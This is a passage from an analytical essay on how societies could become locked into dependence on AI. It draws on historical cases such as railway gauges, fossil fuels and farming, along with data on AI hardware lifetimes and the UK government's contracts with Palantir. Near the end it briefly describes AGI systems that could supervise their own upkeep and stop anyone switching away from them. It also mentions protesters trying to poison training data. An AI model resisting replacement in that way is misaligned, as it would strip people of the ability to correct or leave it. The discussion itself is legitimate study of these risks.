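People might also resist lock-in. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment, chiefly those by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, leave out conflict and public opposition. He objects that their feedback loops always make the danger worse. In these accounts, workers lose income, then political influence, and then the means to recover either. Harm could also provoke opposition that reduces it.

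A made-up example shows how much this omission could matter. Suppose the share of essential work that people could not do without AI starts at zero and rises by 3 percentage points a year. With no resistance, it reaches 100% in about 33 years. Now suppose that for every point of dependence, opponents win back 0.1 points a year through strikes, laws and retraining. Dependence then levels off at 30%, because at that level they win back 3 points a year, which cancels the rise. If they win back only 0.03 points a year for every point of dependence, it still reaches about 78% after 50 years and keeps rising towards 100%.

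One of Jedlička's reasons to expect resistance is that people act on their interpretation of a technology as well as on its measurable effects. Depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing that it is about to fail. Similarly, whether AI caused a round of lay-offs may matter less than whom the public blames for them.

People who lose out can organise, as the English textile workers known as Luddites did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived, but notes that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He imagines "anti-AI radicals" confronting "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry.

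Close contact with AI could lead people to resist it or defend it. Someone who feels a machine is restricting their freedom may try to win that freedom back, a response psychologists call reactance. Yet in one experiment that Jedlička describes, children formed strong bonds with robots in their homes within days, even though the robots could not speak. A generation that grew up with AI carers might defend them.

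He also doubts that disempowerment would happen everywhere in the same way. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so AI is likely to spread at different speeds. This could shorten any lock-in, because a country that adopted AI triage late, for example, would still have nurses who could teach its neighbours the manual procedure.

The critique is a little too sweeping, since Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating damage includes partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt. Jedlička objects to their assumption that an AI-equipped security force could contain a revolt. The disagreement is partly about timing, because strikes lose their leverage once AI can replace the strikers. Early resistance could keep dependence on AI low enough for later resistance to work too.

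Jedlička accepts that resistance may not enable society to turn back. He counts lock-in among the social mechanisms that shape technology, and expects early decisions about training data, alignment and the release of models to leave lasting "foundational imprints" on later systems. He also acknowledges that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, delaying change for decades or even fixing a society's path permanently.

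Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's response to the AI they expect becomes strong enough to redirect its development or use. This could happen before the AI exists, so a widely believed warning could prevent the predicted outcome. He does not say when to expect this point. He thinks the mechanisms could work over years or decades, and that disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. His argument makes the date of lock-in more uncertain, but does not particularly support a timescale of centuries.

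### The cost of abstaining

The best reply to Jedlička is that organisations that hold back on AI lose out to competitors. Suppose a hospital keeps one manual triage shift a week, which adds 2% to its costs. If neighbouring hospitals drop their manual shifts, it may lose the regional contract to one of them. Its managers may share the public's worries about AI and still decide they cannot afford to act on them.

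Narayanan and Kapoor regard such races as an old problem that regulation can often solve. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat operators once competed by cutting corners on safety because other people bore much of the cost, until regulation made the companies bear it themselves. They think safety also helped determine which self-driving car companies succeeded in the market. Waymo had the best safety outcomes of four leading companies, while Cruise lost its licence after a more aggressive rollout and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

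The same approach could protect fallback capacity. If a regulator required every hospital to run a manual shift, all of them would pay the extra 2% and none would lose a contract over it. This works only when the regulator has authority over all the competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, and a country worried about a rival's army has no common regulator to restrain both sides. Their answer is much more persuasive for hospitals than for armed forces, where replacing soldiers with AI would also remove a government's need for their loyalty.

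### Slowing development or deployment

Resistance can slow the development of new AI or the use of existing AI, and the two have different effects on lock-in. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes and attempts to poison training data, both of which aimed to halt work on the most advanced models. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on how its industry could use AI. Such rules directly affect deployment, and if they reserve some tasks for people, people also keep the skills to do them.

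When an AI company pauses training, its next model arrives later, but its customers keep the one they have. Suppose 500 of a country's 1,000 hospitals use an AI triage service, and 50 more adopt it each year. During a six-month pause, another 25 hospitals could adopt the existing version. The pause might delay AI that could enforce a constitution, but it would do little to preserve manual triage. A letter from employees asking for a slower pace would not affect AI development or hospital adoption until managers or legislators acted on it.

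Limits on electricity for data centres fall between the two. If a state stops approving new grid connections, companies have less room to expand both training and everyday services. But existing data centres keep running, and companies may be able to build in another state. Dependence could keep growing until existing capacity is fully used.

Jedlička thinks current protests are too small to halt AI's diffusion, but that they could grow. Even large protests might delay it by less than a century. If adoption would normally take 40 years, and opponents stopped it completely for ten years on three separate occasions, it would take 70 years. Delaying it for 300 years would require an opposition that successive generations kept renewing, or a ban that governments kept enforcing through wars, recessions and changes of ideology. Such a ban would itself be the kind of lasting arrangement that, on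 the wash-out view, people have never managed to create.

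## How long earlier infrastructures took to become hard to leave

People came to depend on railway gauges, fossil fuels and farming, and later found them hard to leave. We can estimate roughly from their histories when each dependence began and how long it lasted, which we cannot do from scenarios about AI. These timescales vary enormously. Railways in the southern United States gave up their gauge in two days after using it for more than fifty years, while farming has lasted for thousands of years and shows no sign of ending.

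### A standard that changed in two days

Track gauge is the distance between the inside faces of the two rails. Trains built for one gauge cannot normally run on another, so a railway's gauge determines which neighbours it can exchange traffic with. Douglas Puffert's *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (2000) found that builders introduced four gauges between 1830 and 1832 and three wider ones by 1848. Most early lines connected a city to its surroundings or to a waterway, and few people expected them to join up.

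In January 1832 an unsigned article in the *American Rail-road Journal* warned that the railway lines would soon meet, and that their different track widths, or gauges, would cause endless transfers and delays. It suggested that two or three of the main states fix a gauge by law, which would probably have been enough to get the others to follow. Nobody took up the idea. By the 1860s the eastern half of the continent had nine regions, each with its own prevailing gauge. In 1865 a train could, on average, reach only 18% of the North American network before meeting a different gauge.

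In the South, most early railways used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, now called standard gauge. But a 5-foot line from Charleston, South Carolina, happened to grow into the region's main network. Connecting 5-foot lines reached Memphis, on the Mississippi, in 1857. After that, a Southern company that changed gauge on its own would have cut itself off from its neighbours. For a railway acting alone, lock-in therefore took about 25 years to set in.

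The region as a whole could still leave. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how it did. The main Southern railways decided in July 1885 to convert the following year, and fixed the dates in February 1886. They altered some of their locomotives and wagons in advance. On the evening of 30 May all traffic stopped, and over the next 36 hours workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. The new width was 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to standard for trains to run through. The share of Southern track compatible with the rest of the country rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887.

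The conversion was cheap. Gross estimates that it cost at least $1.2 million, or about $31 million in 2019 dollars. One railway spent roughly 1.6 times what breaks of gauge had directly cost it the previous year, so it could expect to recover the money in under two years. It could not have done this alone, because a line on the region's border that converted by itself would only have moved the break from one end of its track to the other.

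The railways also belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which gave them an unusual means of acting together. They could use it to agree on a plan, and its fixed prices let them recover the expense. Gross thinks the change might not have happened at that time or on that scale without either collusion or mergers. On shorter routes the share of goods travelling all the way by rail rose from 40% to 56%, but the cartel did not lower its rates, so customers did not share in the savings at first.

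Railways also coordinated without a cartel. Puffert recounts that two American railways helped to pay for a standard-gauge third rail across Ontario in 1865–66, and that the Pennsylvania Railroad leased three lines across Ohio in 1869 and changed their gauge itself. The Erie Railroad, which had used a 6-foot gauge since 1841, laid a third rail along its main line in New York state in the 1870s. More than 20 companies on its branches could then convert when it suited them, and old locomotives stayed in service until they wore out. By 1890 a train from an average point could reach 90% of the continent's network.

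These examples support the earlier point that switching together can undo a lock-in that nobody can escape alone, but they are unusually favourable. Most of the cost of building a railway went into the roadbed, which the crews of 1886 left as it was. Track and equipment in the South cost about $150 a mile to convert, but one narrow-gauge line elsewhere cost $7,500 a mile. A hospital network that had lost its triage nurses would be closer to the expensive case, because it would have to rebuild its nursing staff as well as switch systems.

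### Leaving early and leaving late

European railways show how much the timing of an exit matters. In the late 1830s and 1840s, the Netherlands, the German state of Baden, Russia and Spain chose gauges wider than standard because their engineers thought wider gauges were more advanced. All four came to regret the choice, according to *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001).

The Netherlands soon began losing trade to Belgium, which had standard-gauge connections to Germany. The Dutch converted to standard gauge in the 1850s, after Prussia showed interest in a link to Amsterdam and Rotterdam. Baden converted in 1854–55, just as it began a new round of construction. Russia and Spain exchanged little traffic with the rest of Europe until their networks had grown large and expensive to change, and they still have their wide gauges about 180 years later. One estimate put the cost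 of converting Spain's network at $5 billion.

The cost of leaving a railway standard grew with the size of the network, while the reason to leave grew with cross-border trade. Where trade grew first, the country switched within about 15 years. An AI service whose drawbacks appear in its second year of use is therefore easier to leave, like the Dutch railways, than one whose drawbacks appear in its thirtieth, like the Spanish railways.

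Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the engineer of Britain's Great Western Railway, chose a gauge of 7 feet in the 1830s and argued that the line would need little connection with other railways. By 1845 the need to transfer passengers and goods between trains of different gauges had become a public scandal, and Parliament restricted the wide gauge's spread. The company began converting to the standard gauge in 1868 and did not finish until 1892. To limit the disruption in the meantime, it laid three rails on routes that served both gauges.

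Spain has not yet decided to change the width of its tracks, but during routine maintenance it now installs concrete sleepers that can hold rails at either width, so each repair makes a later conversion cheaper. This is a form of fallback capacity, and it costs far less to add when the old sleepers need replacing anyway.

Standard gauge has never faced a serious challenge where it prevails. George Stephenson took it from mining lines near Newcastle, added half an inch, and used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Most railway engineers today would prefer a slightly wider gauge, but they expect only a small gain from it. Standard gauge has lasted almost two centuries partly because replacing it would bring so little benefit, so its survival is poor evidence that societies put up with seriously harmful arrangements for that long.

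### Fossil fuels

Energy systems are harder to change than railway gauges because many more things have to change with them. In *Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (2000), Gregory Unruh argued that industrial economies had become locked into fossil fuels as technologies and institutions developed together into what he called a "techno-institutional complex".

Electricity is one example of an infrastructure that became hard to leave. Larger power systems made electricity cheaper, so customers used more of it. Rising demand gave regulators a reason to approve more power stations, and utilities earned a return on what they built. Engineering schools trained people to run the system, and the industry's companies and unions had an interest in defending it. Cleaner technologies could therefore struggle to spread even where they had economic advantages.

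American generating plants of the 1920s and 1930s had useful lives of 40 to 50 years, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Utilities could have left fossil fuels when those plants wore out, but they often built new plants that burned coal, oil or gas. Sunk costs alone would have delayed a change by one generation of equipment. Reliance on fossil fuels continued into the next generation because of fuel suppliers, trained engineers and rules written for the old system.

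Unruh gave no date for the onset of carbon lock-in. The first public power stations opened in 1882 and the first petrol cars appeared in 1885. By about 1950, homes, roads and factories in rich countries depended on cheap fossil energy, and giving it up quickly would have been ruinous. That suggests lock-in took around 70 years to develop, though a historian could defend a date two decades before or after 1950.

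Solar power shows that a locked-in system can begin to change from within. Bell Labs made the first silicon solar cell in 1954. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, estimates that solar took an average of 56 years to reach a country and wind power took 23, counting only countries for which a date could be estimated. Solar then grew very fast. Its output doubled in the three years to 2024, when it produced about 7% of the world's electricity, according to the energy think tank Ember. Fossil fuels still produced nearly 60%.

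Solar power could use the existing grid, an advantage many alternatives lack. A household that switches to solar electricity keeps its wiring and appliances. Electric cars, by contrast, need chargers in place of filling stations. Fink and colleagues measure the diffusion of electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype and find an average lag of 37 years, but motorists could already buy electric cars in the 1890s. The rejected technology came back after a century, once batteries had improved and governments wanted an alternative to petrol.

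The rise of solar has not made anyone less dependent on electricity. It is therefore encouraging evidence that people can escape particular suppliers and technologies, but hardly any evidence about functional dependence.

### Farming

Farming is the clearest case of functional dependence, because populations eventually grew too large to survive without it. People in south-west Asia began to cultivate cereals more than 10,000 years ago. At first they could go back to hunting and gathering after a bad harvest, because wild food still made up much of their diet.

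Population growth gradually removed that option. Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel (2011), in *When the World's Population Took Off*, studied the ages of skeletons in ancient cemeteries. A population with a higher birth rate contains more children, so it leaves a larger share of young skeletons. That share rose abruptly in many regions when farming arrived, and he estimated that women then had about two more births each than before.

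A hypothetical example shows how long farming might take to rule out a return to gathering. Suppose a valley's wild food can support 1,000 people, and 500 live there when farming begins. If the population grows by 0.1% a year, it passes 1,000 after about 690 years, or some 28 generations. At 0.5% a year, it takes about 140 years. Nobody in the valley chooses to give up the option of gathering, and the villagers who started farming are long dead by the time it disappears. An agreement like that of 1886 would not help their descendants, because many of them would starve if they all returned to gathering at once.

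Yet some regions did retreat from farming. Stephen Shennan and colleagues (2013), in *Regional Population Collapse Followed Initial Agriculture Booms in Mid-Holocene Europe*, roughly estimated population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period. In many parts of Europe, these estimates rose after farming arrived and then fell steeply. They found no link with climate and could only speculate about causes within the societies.

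Britain may have gone furthest in abandoning crops. *Did Neolithic Farming Fail?* (Stevens and Fuller, 2012) argues that cereal growing arrived there around 4000 BC but had largely lapsed by 3300 BC. People then lived mainly from their herds until about 1500 BC, when cultivation revived strongly. The population declined over the same period. Seven centuries of growing crops had not made the practice irreversible, although people kept their animals and did not return to living on wild food alone. The change was possible because there were fewer people to feed, and a modern society is unlikely to choose population decline as a way out.

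### How long technologies take to arrive

Case studies cover only a few technologies, so economists have also measured how quickly technologies spread across larger samples. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) gives a much-quoted average of 45 years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country, a period called the adoption lag. The paper used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. A 2008 draft of the paper gave an average of 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, so the average describes few individual cases well.

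Records of first use are often missing, so the draft infers the lags from the shape of each country's growth in use. In its model, a technology consists of many successive versions, and each new version raises output by less as versions accumulate. A country whose use is still in the steep part of the curve therefore probably started late. The estimates depend on this model as well as the data, and they were precise and plausible for about two-thirds of the country-technology pairs.

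Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies had shorter lags throughout the two centuries they studied, including long before the internet. Fink and colleagues extended the method to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The average was 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. On the trend across their whole sample, a technology invented 62 years after another has half the lag.

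If that trend continued, a technology invented in 2022 would take about 8 years to reach a typical country. The trend for inventions since 1990 alone would give less than 2 years. But the later trend is based on 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, and the data count everyone the networks cover, whether or not they use them. 4G launched in 2009 and its data end in 2023, so the average leaves out any country that takes 20 years to adopt it. The paper's abstract gives a lag of 15 years for technologies since 2000, but its estimates for 3G and 4G are 7 and 2 years.

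The date a technology arrives is also a poor guide to how deeply people depend on it. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that adoption lags in poor and rich countries had converged, while the gap in how intensively they used the technologies had widened. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies do, although they use 4G more. A ministry that buys its first AI system has adopted the technology, but may still be able to work without it for decades. Shorter adoption lags let dependence begin sooner, but don't determine how long it then takes to build up.

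### The timings side by side

None of this research directly dates when lock-in began, so the third column of the table is a judgement based on the events described above.

| Case | Introduced | Hard to leave | How long it has lasted | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-foot gauge, US South | 1830–32 | By the late 1850s for one railway, never for all together | About 55 years | Joint conversion in 1886 |
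| Dutch and Baden wide gauges | Around 1840 | Not before they converted | About 15 years | Early conversion to gain trade |
| Great Western 7-foot gauge | 1830s | By the 1860s | Over 50 years | Gradual conversion, 1868–92 |
| Russian and Spanish wide gauges | Late 1830s and 1840s | Within a few decades, as networks grew | About 180 years so far | Still in use |
| Standard gauge | 1830 | By about 1870 in North America | Almost 200 years so far | Still in use |
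| Fossil-fuelled electricity and transport | 1880s | Around 1950 in rich countries | About 140 years so far | Partial replacement by solar, wind and electric vehicles |
| Farming | Over 10,000 years ago | After several generations to many centuries | Over 10,000 years | Regional retreats when population fell |

Railways and energy systems took decades to become hard to leave. Farming is the only case that suggests the process could take centuries, and it was slow because human populations grow slowly. Dependence on AI has no such biological limit and can grow as fast as organisations buy services and stop teaching the old procedures, so railways are probably a better guide to how soon AI could become hard to leave.

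Durations follow no such pattern. The American South's 5-foot gauge and the Spanish gauge were both well established within a few decades, yet only the South later converted. Puffert suggests that some regions never resolved their gauge differences because conversion may cost too much for the traffic it would bring, or because the railways may belong to different states that cannot share the gains. AI infrastructure that crosses national borders could face the second problem even if it were cheap to change.

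### What the historical record leaves out

The table contains only systems that became important enough for somebody to study. Many others disappeared early and left few traces. Suppose people introduce 100 infrastructures, abandon 80 after 10 years and keep the other 20 for 200 years. A historian who knows only about those 20 will report an average life of 200 years, when the true average is 48.

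North American narrow-gauge railways are a well-documented failure that a list of famous standards would leave out. Promoters built them from 1871 because they believed narrower track would be much cheaper to build and run. The savings were disappointing, and enthusiasm collapsed in 1883 when two companies trying to form a line from Ohio to Texas failed. The United States had 11,669 miles of narrow-gauge track in 1885, and by 2000, Puffert reports, it had under 100 miles, all of it for tourists.

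Survivorship can also distort estimates of how long systems take to become hard to leave. If a new system has a 5% chance of being dropped each year until it becomes hard to leave, one that needs 10 years has a 60% chance of getting that far, while one that needs 50 years has only an 8% chance. Systems that lock in quickly will then be heavily over-represented among those we remember, so the railway cases may make quick lock-in look more typical than it is.

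The diffusion studies have a similar weakness. Fink and colleagues deliberately chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries adopted widely, and used only the 57% of their estimates that were plausible and precise. Their averages therefore measure how fast successful technologies spread and can't be used to estimate how likely a new one is to succeed.

A more basic difference is that none of these systems could maintain or defend itself. Rails wear out, and each replacement gives people a chance to choose again. Some founders tried to protect their arrangements. The Erie Railroad's promoters chose an unusual gauge partly to stop traffic passing to rival lines, but it kept out more traffic than it kept in, and the managers changed it once it was losing them business. North Carolina banned the 5-foot gauge to steer trade towards its own ports, but its railways had joined the national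 standard by the end of the century.

Jedlička treats historical analogies as aids to thought and does not expect AI to repeat any of them exactly. The analogies fit AI services that people operate, repair and can decide to replace. They fit much less well the AGI-enforced constitutions that Finnveden and colleagues describe, because AI of that kind could supervise its own upkeep and stop anyone who tried to switch to another system. Lock-in could then last far longer than the durations in the table. It might also begin sooner, if the system's owners used it to stop users from leaving together while that was still cheap.

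## Whether short-lived hardware and competition keep exits open

Companies replace AI chips far more often than railways replaced their track. If most of the capital in AI infrastructure loses its value within years, its owners must soon decide whether to buy it again, so it is not obvious how the equipment could bind anyone for decades. Customers seem even freer, because they can move to a rival AI service when a contract ends. But owners who must keep buying chips need customers who keep paying, and a customer's stored data and working habits can be harder to move than its subscription.

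### How long the equipment lasts

Kshirsagar puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years, because newer chips soon outclass it and heavy use wears it out. By contrast, American railway track laid in the 1880s was still worth using in the 1920s, and locomotives and wagons lasted 20 to 40 years.

Cloud companies have kept AI chips for longer than three years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Google Cloud withdrew its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft's Azure withdrew the V100 after eight. These figures count from launch, so a card bought two years later would have served two years less. Few cards break. At NCSA, an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced only six of 1,056 A100 and H100 cards, at annual rates of 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. The records cover about two and a half years for the A100s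 and five months for the H100s, so they can't show how often older cards fail.

Companies also choose a useful life for their equipment and spread its cost over that period in their accounts. A $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to expenses over four years, but $5,000 a year over eight (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). In January 2025, Meta lengthened the useful life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years. This cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to a company filing cited in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026). The investor Michael Burry thinks such lives are too long, and estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Rajgopal thinks the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounts are right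 or that the investment paid off.

Second-hand prices support the longer estimates for now. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier, because computing power was scarce. Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* cites figures from the firm Silicon Data that put Nvidia's newer B200 at 158% of its original price. It also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects chips to last eight years or more, though his company sells them. Because the prices reflect a shortage, they do not show what a three-year-old chip would fetch in a slump, which is the case that worries Kshirsagar.

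Buildings last longer than chips, though estimates of their lifespan vary too. Microsoft raised the expected life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years in October 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. The article also cites a 2024 Uptime Institute study that found an average data-centre life of 11.3 years.

| Asset | Life in years | What the figure measures |
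|---|---|---|
| AI chips, Kshirsagar | 1–3 | Time until newer chips or wear make them uncompetitive |
| Meta's servers, Feeley | 5.5 | Life assumed in the accounts |
| Cloud chips, Zeoli | 7–9 | Time from launch to withdrawal |
| Data centres, ServerNews | 11.3 | Average found by the Uptime Institute |
| Microsoft's buildings, ServerNews | 25 | Life assumed in the accounts |
| Power plants of the 1920s and 1930s, Kshirsagar | 40–50 | Useful life |

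### Repeated choices and repeated bills

A company that replaces its chips every six years goes through about four sets of chips in a building that lasts 25 years. At each replacement, it could choose another chip maker, buy fewer chips or lease the site to someone else.

If a fast-growing AI industry stopped buying chips, wear alone would shrink it slowly at first. For example, if purchases had doubled every year and every chip worked for exactly six years, just over half of the chips would be in their first year when purchases stopped. 89% of the chips would still be running after three years and 51% after five, and the last would stop a year later. A country that wanted AI capacity to lapse would have to keep up a freeze on purchases for most of those six years, but six years is still far less than the life of a railway or a power plant.

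Because the hardware is short-lived, owners must keep spending just to maintain capacity. The research company Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030, according to InfoCom's *Η Gartner προειδοποιεί για χάσμα μεταξύ επενδύσεων και εσόδων στις υποδομές AI* (2026). To cover their costs and earn a 12% return, data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion in cumulative revenue by 2030. Gartner forecasts at most $3.6 trillion, about 42% of that, and thinks more than $3.5 trillion of investment could be at risk of write-downs.

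Huang is much more optimistic. He says that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $50 billion and brings in about $40 billion a year. Gartner also assumes in its warning that providers will keep spending at their present pace, and they may not. Microsoft has already cut its spending plan for the 2027 financial year from $175 billion to $170 billion, although it blamed late delivery of data-centre capacity by partners, not weak demand.

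Whichever forecast is right, many people outside the AI companies now need demand for AI to continue. The Lowy Institute points out that infrastructure built with borrowed money depends on steady use and predictable returns, and that investment by the largest technology companies has become a significant part of American and global growth. Banks that have lent against data centres have a reason to oppose limits on AI, as do finance ministers counting on that growth.

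The longest commitments are for electricity. A utility might spend $2 billion on a power plant with a 40-year life to serve a data centre on a 15-year contract. If the utility recovers the cost evenly over the plant's life, it will still have $1.25 billion to recover when the contract ends. By then, the data centre's owner may have replaced its chips twice and be free to leave. The utility would look for another large customer, because otherwise households would have to pay for the plant.

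If Gartner's $7 trillion were split as in the McKinsey projection mentioned earlier, about $2.8 trillion (40%) would go to these longer-lived assets, namely power, cooling and construction. But a power plant can also supply a factory or a city, so it ties a region to large users of electricity more than to AI in particular.

A slump could leave customers with fewer suppliers even if the chips had not locked them in. After the railway and telecom busts, track and fibre stayed in use for decades, though their owners could not capture most of the benefit. Kshirsagar expects two-year-old chips, by contrast, to be comparatively worthless in a bust, so that only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta would have enough cash to keep buying new ones. Gartner predicts that over 80% of "neoclouds", companies that rent out computing power built for AI, will stop operating independently by 2030.

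If Zeoli is right about chips' working lives, new owners could instead buy bankrupt companies' chips cheaply and run them for years. That would help small competitors. It would also make AI services cheaper, so more customers would come to rely on them.

### Changing the model and moving the data

The model is often the easiest part of an AI service for a customer to replace. An engineer whose firm runs document-search systems for dozens of clients writes on the blog Tech Trenches that a well-designed system can switch to another provider's model by changing one line of configuration. Engineers must then test the new model, because it will behave differently even if the interface is the same.

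Stored data is harder to move. Many search systems convert each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then look for documents with similar numbers. In April 2026 OpenAI mistakenly announced that it would retire an embedding model that the engineer's clients relied on. It corrected the notice the same day, but he had already begun to work out what switching would involve. Each model arranges its numbers differently, so searching the old embeddings with a new model would return results that looked plausible but were meaningless. His firm would have had to convert millions of documents again, rebuild the indexes and test the results, which he estimated would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

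Almost all of that expense is skilled labour. The model costs two cents per million tokens (words or word fragments), so converting ten million documents of 1,000 tokens each would cost $200. Leaving would be far more expensive for a customer that had not kept the original documents.

Open-weight models give customers another way out. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them, and no supplier can withdraw a copy the customer already holds. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best proprietary ones. A hospital could leave its triage vendor and run a model about as good as the best proprietary one from four months earlier, though it would still have to connect the model to its records and check that it was safe. Kshirsagar considers open-weight models the main counterweight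 to the large cloud companies, and wants public access to computing power and rules on interoperability to support these models.

Running an open model still takes chips, and few companies supply them in quantity. Cheaper AI services may not make running one cheaper. According to Multiplayer.it, the investor Gavin Baker says that hourly chip rents have risen sharply while token prices have fallen, because each hour now yields more useful output. A hospital that buys a finished service gains from cheaper tokens, while one that rents chips to run its own model pays the higher rent.

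Chip production is also concentrated. The Lowy Institute says the AI boom relies on Asian production networks for semiconductors, memory chips and server assembly. Rival AI services may therefore depend on the same factories.

Competing AI providers may also be subject to the same government. Tech Trenches reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block its two newest models for all foreign nationals, and that Anthropic switched them off for everyone. One returned after nineteen days. A British hospital with a second American provider in reserve could have switched to it on that occasion, but not if the order had covered both companies.

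Providers can also see more of their customers' business than earlier infrastructure owners could. Kshirsagar notes that a railway company knew little about which farms along its line were most profitable, and faced large obstacles to farming itself. An AI company can see from the use of its models which customers' products are succeeding, and may already sell competing software. A customer can still leave, but by then the provider may be using what it has learned to compete with that customer.

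Large buyers have more power to keep their options open. In *Rewiring the state* (2026), the UK Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that the public sector depends on a few large providers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In October 2026 the government agreed to develop a strategy against such lock-in, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). It also plans to pool the roughly £1 billion a year that departments spend on cloud services, with the first stage due in late 2027. One aim is to rely less on individual suppliers, according to DCMS's *Launch of new National Cloud Infrastructure Programme*. Like the hospitals that switch together, a pooled buyer can demand open standards that no single department could win, but pooling could also deepen the dependence if most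 of the work went to one company.

### A three-year exit from a nine-day system

The British government's dealings with Palantir, an American software company, give some idea of how long it takes to leave a supplier. The two systems involved are data platforms, which combine records from many organisations. They are similar to AI services but not the same, and the obstacles to leaving are similar too, including stored data, staff who know one product and software that the supplier owns.

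Homes for Ukraine, a scheme under which British households host refugees, opened on 14 March 2022. By late August 2023 it had brought 131,000 people to the UK, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Homes for Ukraine scheme* (2023). Its main data system used information from the Home Office, local authorities and the Border Force to track checks and arrivals. Tech Monitor reports that Palantir offered the system free for six months and had it running within nine days.

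The Stack's *Government warned over free and competition free Palantir contracts* reports that when the housing ministry signed a paid contract with Palantir in September 2022, without a competition, its civil servants accepted that they should plan to move away after 12 months because Palantir might not offer the best value. In early 2023 the ministry looked into another platform but decided against it. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Homes for Ukraine* attributes this to a new supplier's start-up costs, the risk of delay and possible problems with quality.

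The ministry then built its own replacement, which it describes in *From emergency to sustainability* (MHCLG, 2026). The account doesn't name Palantir and refers only to a "supplier-owned platform".

| Date | Step | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Palantir's system starts | Free for six months, with £3.5m in fees waived |
| September 2022 | 12-month contract | £4.5m |
| Early 2023 | Ministry considers leaving and stays | |
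| September 2023 | 12-month extension | £5.5m |
| Summer 2024 | Ministry starts building its own system | |
| September 2025 | New system goes live and the ministry leaves its supplier | Saves millions of pounds a year |

The known payments come to £10 million, which understates the total because the 2023 extension covered only one of the two years before the exit.

The technical work, including moving three years of data, took a little over a year. Building began nearly two years after officials first accepted that they should leave. That delay may have been reasonable. A replacement that cost £6 million and saved £3 million a year (invented figures) would have needed two years of use to pay for itself. In 2023 the government had not yet decided whether refugees could stay beyond their three-year visas, so officials could not be sure the system would be used for that long. A series of one-year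 renewals can keep a government on the same system for a long time, even if each renewal is sensible.

Some circumstances made this exit easier than most. The ministry had three years of research on how people used the service, and standard government designs to copy. It could also train users itself, through drop-in sessions and written guidance. Scottish and Welsh councils had always used their own systems, so not all of the work depended on Palantir. Tech Trenches reports that Palantir takes the exit as proof that there was no lock-in. It shows that the ministry could leave, but doing so took three and a half years, for a system that had started in nine days.

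### The NHS and its break clause

The National Health Service has a much larger arrangement with the same company. Its Federated Data Platform connects records from different hospital systems so staff can schedule operations or plan discharges. The award notice, Contracts Finder's *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2025), values the contract at £182 million up to 15 February 2027. The full arrangement could cost up to £330 million over seven years.

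NHS England's contract with Palantir seems well designed for leaving. According to its *Contract explainer*, NHS England committed to only three years from March 2024, with options to extend by two years, then one, then one more. It can export its data at any time, it owns the data model it commissioned, and the contract sets terms for moving to another supplier. But Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the underlying software, so a new supplier would have to rebuild whatever depends on it.

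The option not to extend the contract in March 2027 became known as the break clause. Two select committees recommended using the clause, and the government had to decide by December 2026, according to the parliamentary briefing *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026). Ministers reviewing the deal concluded that removing Palantir would be "too disruptive", according to a Financial Times report cited in The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract*.

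On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS contract would continue for two more years and end in 2029. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* that Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and promised a new tender that would favour open standards. The tender will begin in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid.

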